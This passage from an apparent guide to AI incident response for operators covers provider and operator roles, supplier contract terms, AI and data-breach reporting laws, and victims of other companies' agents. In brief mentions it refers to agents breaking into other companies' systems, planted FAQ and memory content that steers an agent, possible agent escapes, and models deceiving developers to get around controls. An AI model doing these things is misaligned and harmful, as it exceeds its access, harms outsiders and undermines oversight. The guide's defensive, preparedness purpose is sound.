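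Johnson also reports that the agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being informed of the risks. This recommendation suits ordinary operators too, with an adjustment. For a live service, waiting for an executive to approve a pause could be expensive, so the shoe shop should let the engineer on duty stop the agent and make an executive accountable for the restart.

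In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the gaps in preparedness and response that participants discussed at its May workshop. The areas for future work include updating SP 800-61, exploring new resources to help model developers prepare, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. Of these gaps, unclear responsibility is the one an operator is most likely to run into during an overnight incident.

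### Who sees the harm and who holds the model

When an operator rents its model from a provider, an incident involves both companies, but the provider doesn't know the affected customers. Each company can answer questions about it that the other can't.

| Question | Operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers relied on the false promise? | Knows from its orders and refunds | Can't tell who acted on an answer |
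| Did the model or its servers change on Tuesday? | Can only infer this from tests | Has the release records |
| Did the same attack hit other companies? | Sees only its own traffic | May be able to search across customers |
| Who can stop the promises now? | Can block the topic within minutes | Can usually do little except cut off the whole account |
| Who can correct the weights? | No access | Can retrain or replace the model |

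Operators usually see harm before providers do. If they don't report it, the provider may go on supplying a system with the same fault to thousands of other businesses. A provider that notices an attack on one customer can warn the others only if it knows whom to contact. Both sides therefore need a contact address that someone monitors, including at weekends.

The problem gets worse when more companies are involved. In one of the Japan AI Safety Institute's hypothetical scenarios, Company D builds a model, Company E retrains it, and Company F uses it to plan production. Some of the training data is mislabeled. Neither D nor E kept logs of the retraining, so nobody can find the cause of the bad plans, and F ends the contract. In a better version of the scenario, E passes on a history of the training data with the model.

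The institute favours a common format for this, an "SBOM for AI". A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, and the AI version would add data sets and other details from everyone in the chain. It would help the shop learn that its model shares a poisoned data set with one that failed elsewhere, but it wouldn't help with the planted FAQ, which entered the system after everyone had delivered their components.

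### What a contract can require

CISA recommends in its general cybersecurity performance goals that contracts require suppliers to notify customers of security incidents and vulnerabilities. The customer sets the time limit according to its own risk. "Promptly" is a poor limit because it leaves the two sides to argue over its meaning during an incident.

The limit matters partly because legal deadlines can depend on it. Suppose intruders copy customers' conversations from a provider's servers, and the contract gives the provider ten days to tell the shop. If the provider takes all ten days and the shop then takes the 72 hours that European data protection law allows, the regulator hears about the theft on day 13. If the contract required the provider to tell the shop within 24 hours, the regulator would hear by day 4.

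To trace an incident, the engineer needs the provider's logs as well as notice. The contract should also require the provider to preserve its logs when the shop asks, and specify how long it keeps them otherwise, since a planted memory may do no damage for weeks. The shop also needs permission to show the logs to a regulator or an outside investigator.

The contract should also require the provider to announce model updates in advance and to keep the old version available for a fixed period, say 90 days, so that the shop can go back to it. In return, the shop should report faults in enough detail for the provider to reproduce them.

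A small business can't negotiate much of this with a provider that has millions of customers. But the business can compare standard terms before choosing a provider, and can sometimes buy a business subscription with better terms. Where the terms are weak, it should keep its own copies of inputs and outputs and have a tested second model ready, since it can do both without the provider's agreement.

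### Reporting duties in December 2026

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. Incident reporting, by contrast, is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has happened. Near misses usually belong in the exchange, and legal deadlines apply only to formal reports.

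Laws written specifically for AI incidents place reporting duties mostly on companies that build models or AI products. Operators are more likely to have duties under older data and security laws.

| Law | Who must report | What | Deadline | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
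| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025; models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Postponed with the other rules for high-risk systems |
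| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation that decides how and why to use the data | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | In force since 2018 |
| US rule for critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Not final |

California's law applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, except for imminent dangers to life, which they must report to a suitable public safety authority.

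The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

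California's reporting duty would therefore often not cover a model that breaks into a supplier's website but injures nobody. Nor would it cover false statements about a returns policy, however many there were. New York's law will give developers less time to report than California's does, but it also applies to frontier model developers, so the shoe shop has no duty to report under either law.

In the EU, Article 73 would apply to more companies. A serious incident includes death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table count from when the provider learns of the incident, and it may send an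 incomplete report first.

The provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Its response plan should therefore have engineers copy the evidence before they repair anything.

The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments move the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the dates again nearer the time, since the EU has already moved them once.

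"Provider" also has a wider meaning in the Act than in most discussions of hosted models. It includes a company that develops a high-risk system and markets it under its own name, even if another company trained the underlying model. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model would therefore have to report serious incidents under Article 73. An employer that uses the tool is a "deployer". Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

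Article 55 covers the models themselves, if they pose systemic risk. The EU presumes they do when their training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The article sets no reporting deadline in days, but companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to send a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

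For most operators, the data protection deadline is the one to put on the first page of the plan. If the shop's agent emails European customers' addresses to an unknown domain, the shop probably has 72 hours, including weekends, to report the leak after becoming aware of it. Every US state also has its own data breach law. These laws depend less than the AI guides do on whether an attacker or a malfunction caused the leak, so they are easier to apply in the first hours.

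The pending US rule would add a reporting duty for operators in critical infrastructure. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gave September as the expected date. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. CISA has meanwhile expanded its reporting form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. These details are more useful for describing a break-in than an incident in which an assistant gave dangerous advice.

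Reporting deadlines start from different events, such as discovering an incident or establishing its likely cause. The incident commander should therefore write down when the team learned each important fact, because a lawyer can't reconstruct this afterwards. A lawyer can work out in advance which laws apply, and the plan should also name the person who sends each report.

### People harmed by somebody else's agent

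When an agent breaks into another company's system, the victim has no contract with the agent's operator and may know nothing about the operator or the agent. If the intrusion exposes personal data, the victim may have to report the breach within 72 hours, while the agent's developer may have no duty to report it under California's AI law.

The October practices include coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying the government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10). The agencies also want organisations to set up channels in advance through which outsiders can report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed", which is unfair if it means that the October practices omit them.

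The complaint is much stronger when it is about power. All ten practices are voluntary, so a victim can't insist on any of them. They are also written for the organisation that runs the agent. That organisation decides whether an incident has occurred, and it may prefer to conclude that none has.

Some victims may never find out. Johnson reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. In the Philadelphia case, the developer did tell the police that a false murder tip had come from Claude, but they didn't learn this for 81 days.

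The shoe shop can do more than the voluntary minimum at little expense. Its agent can identify itself and give a contact address whenever it visits another company's website, so an administrator who sees something odd in the logs knows whom to ask. The shop's plan can set a deadline for warning affected outsiders, perhaps 24 hours after the shop identifies them, whatever caused the agent's behaviour. The warning should list the times, accounts and actions involved, and any passwords the agent may have seen, because the victim must contain its own incident and is starting late.
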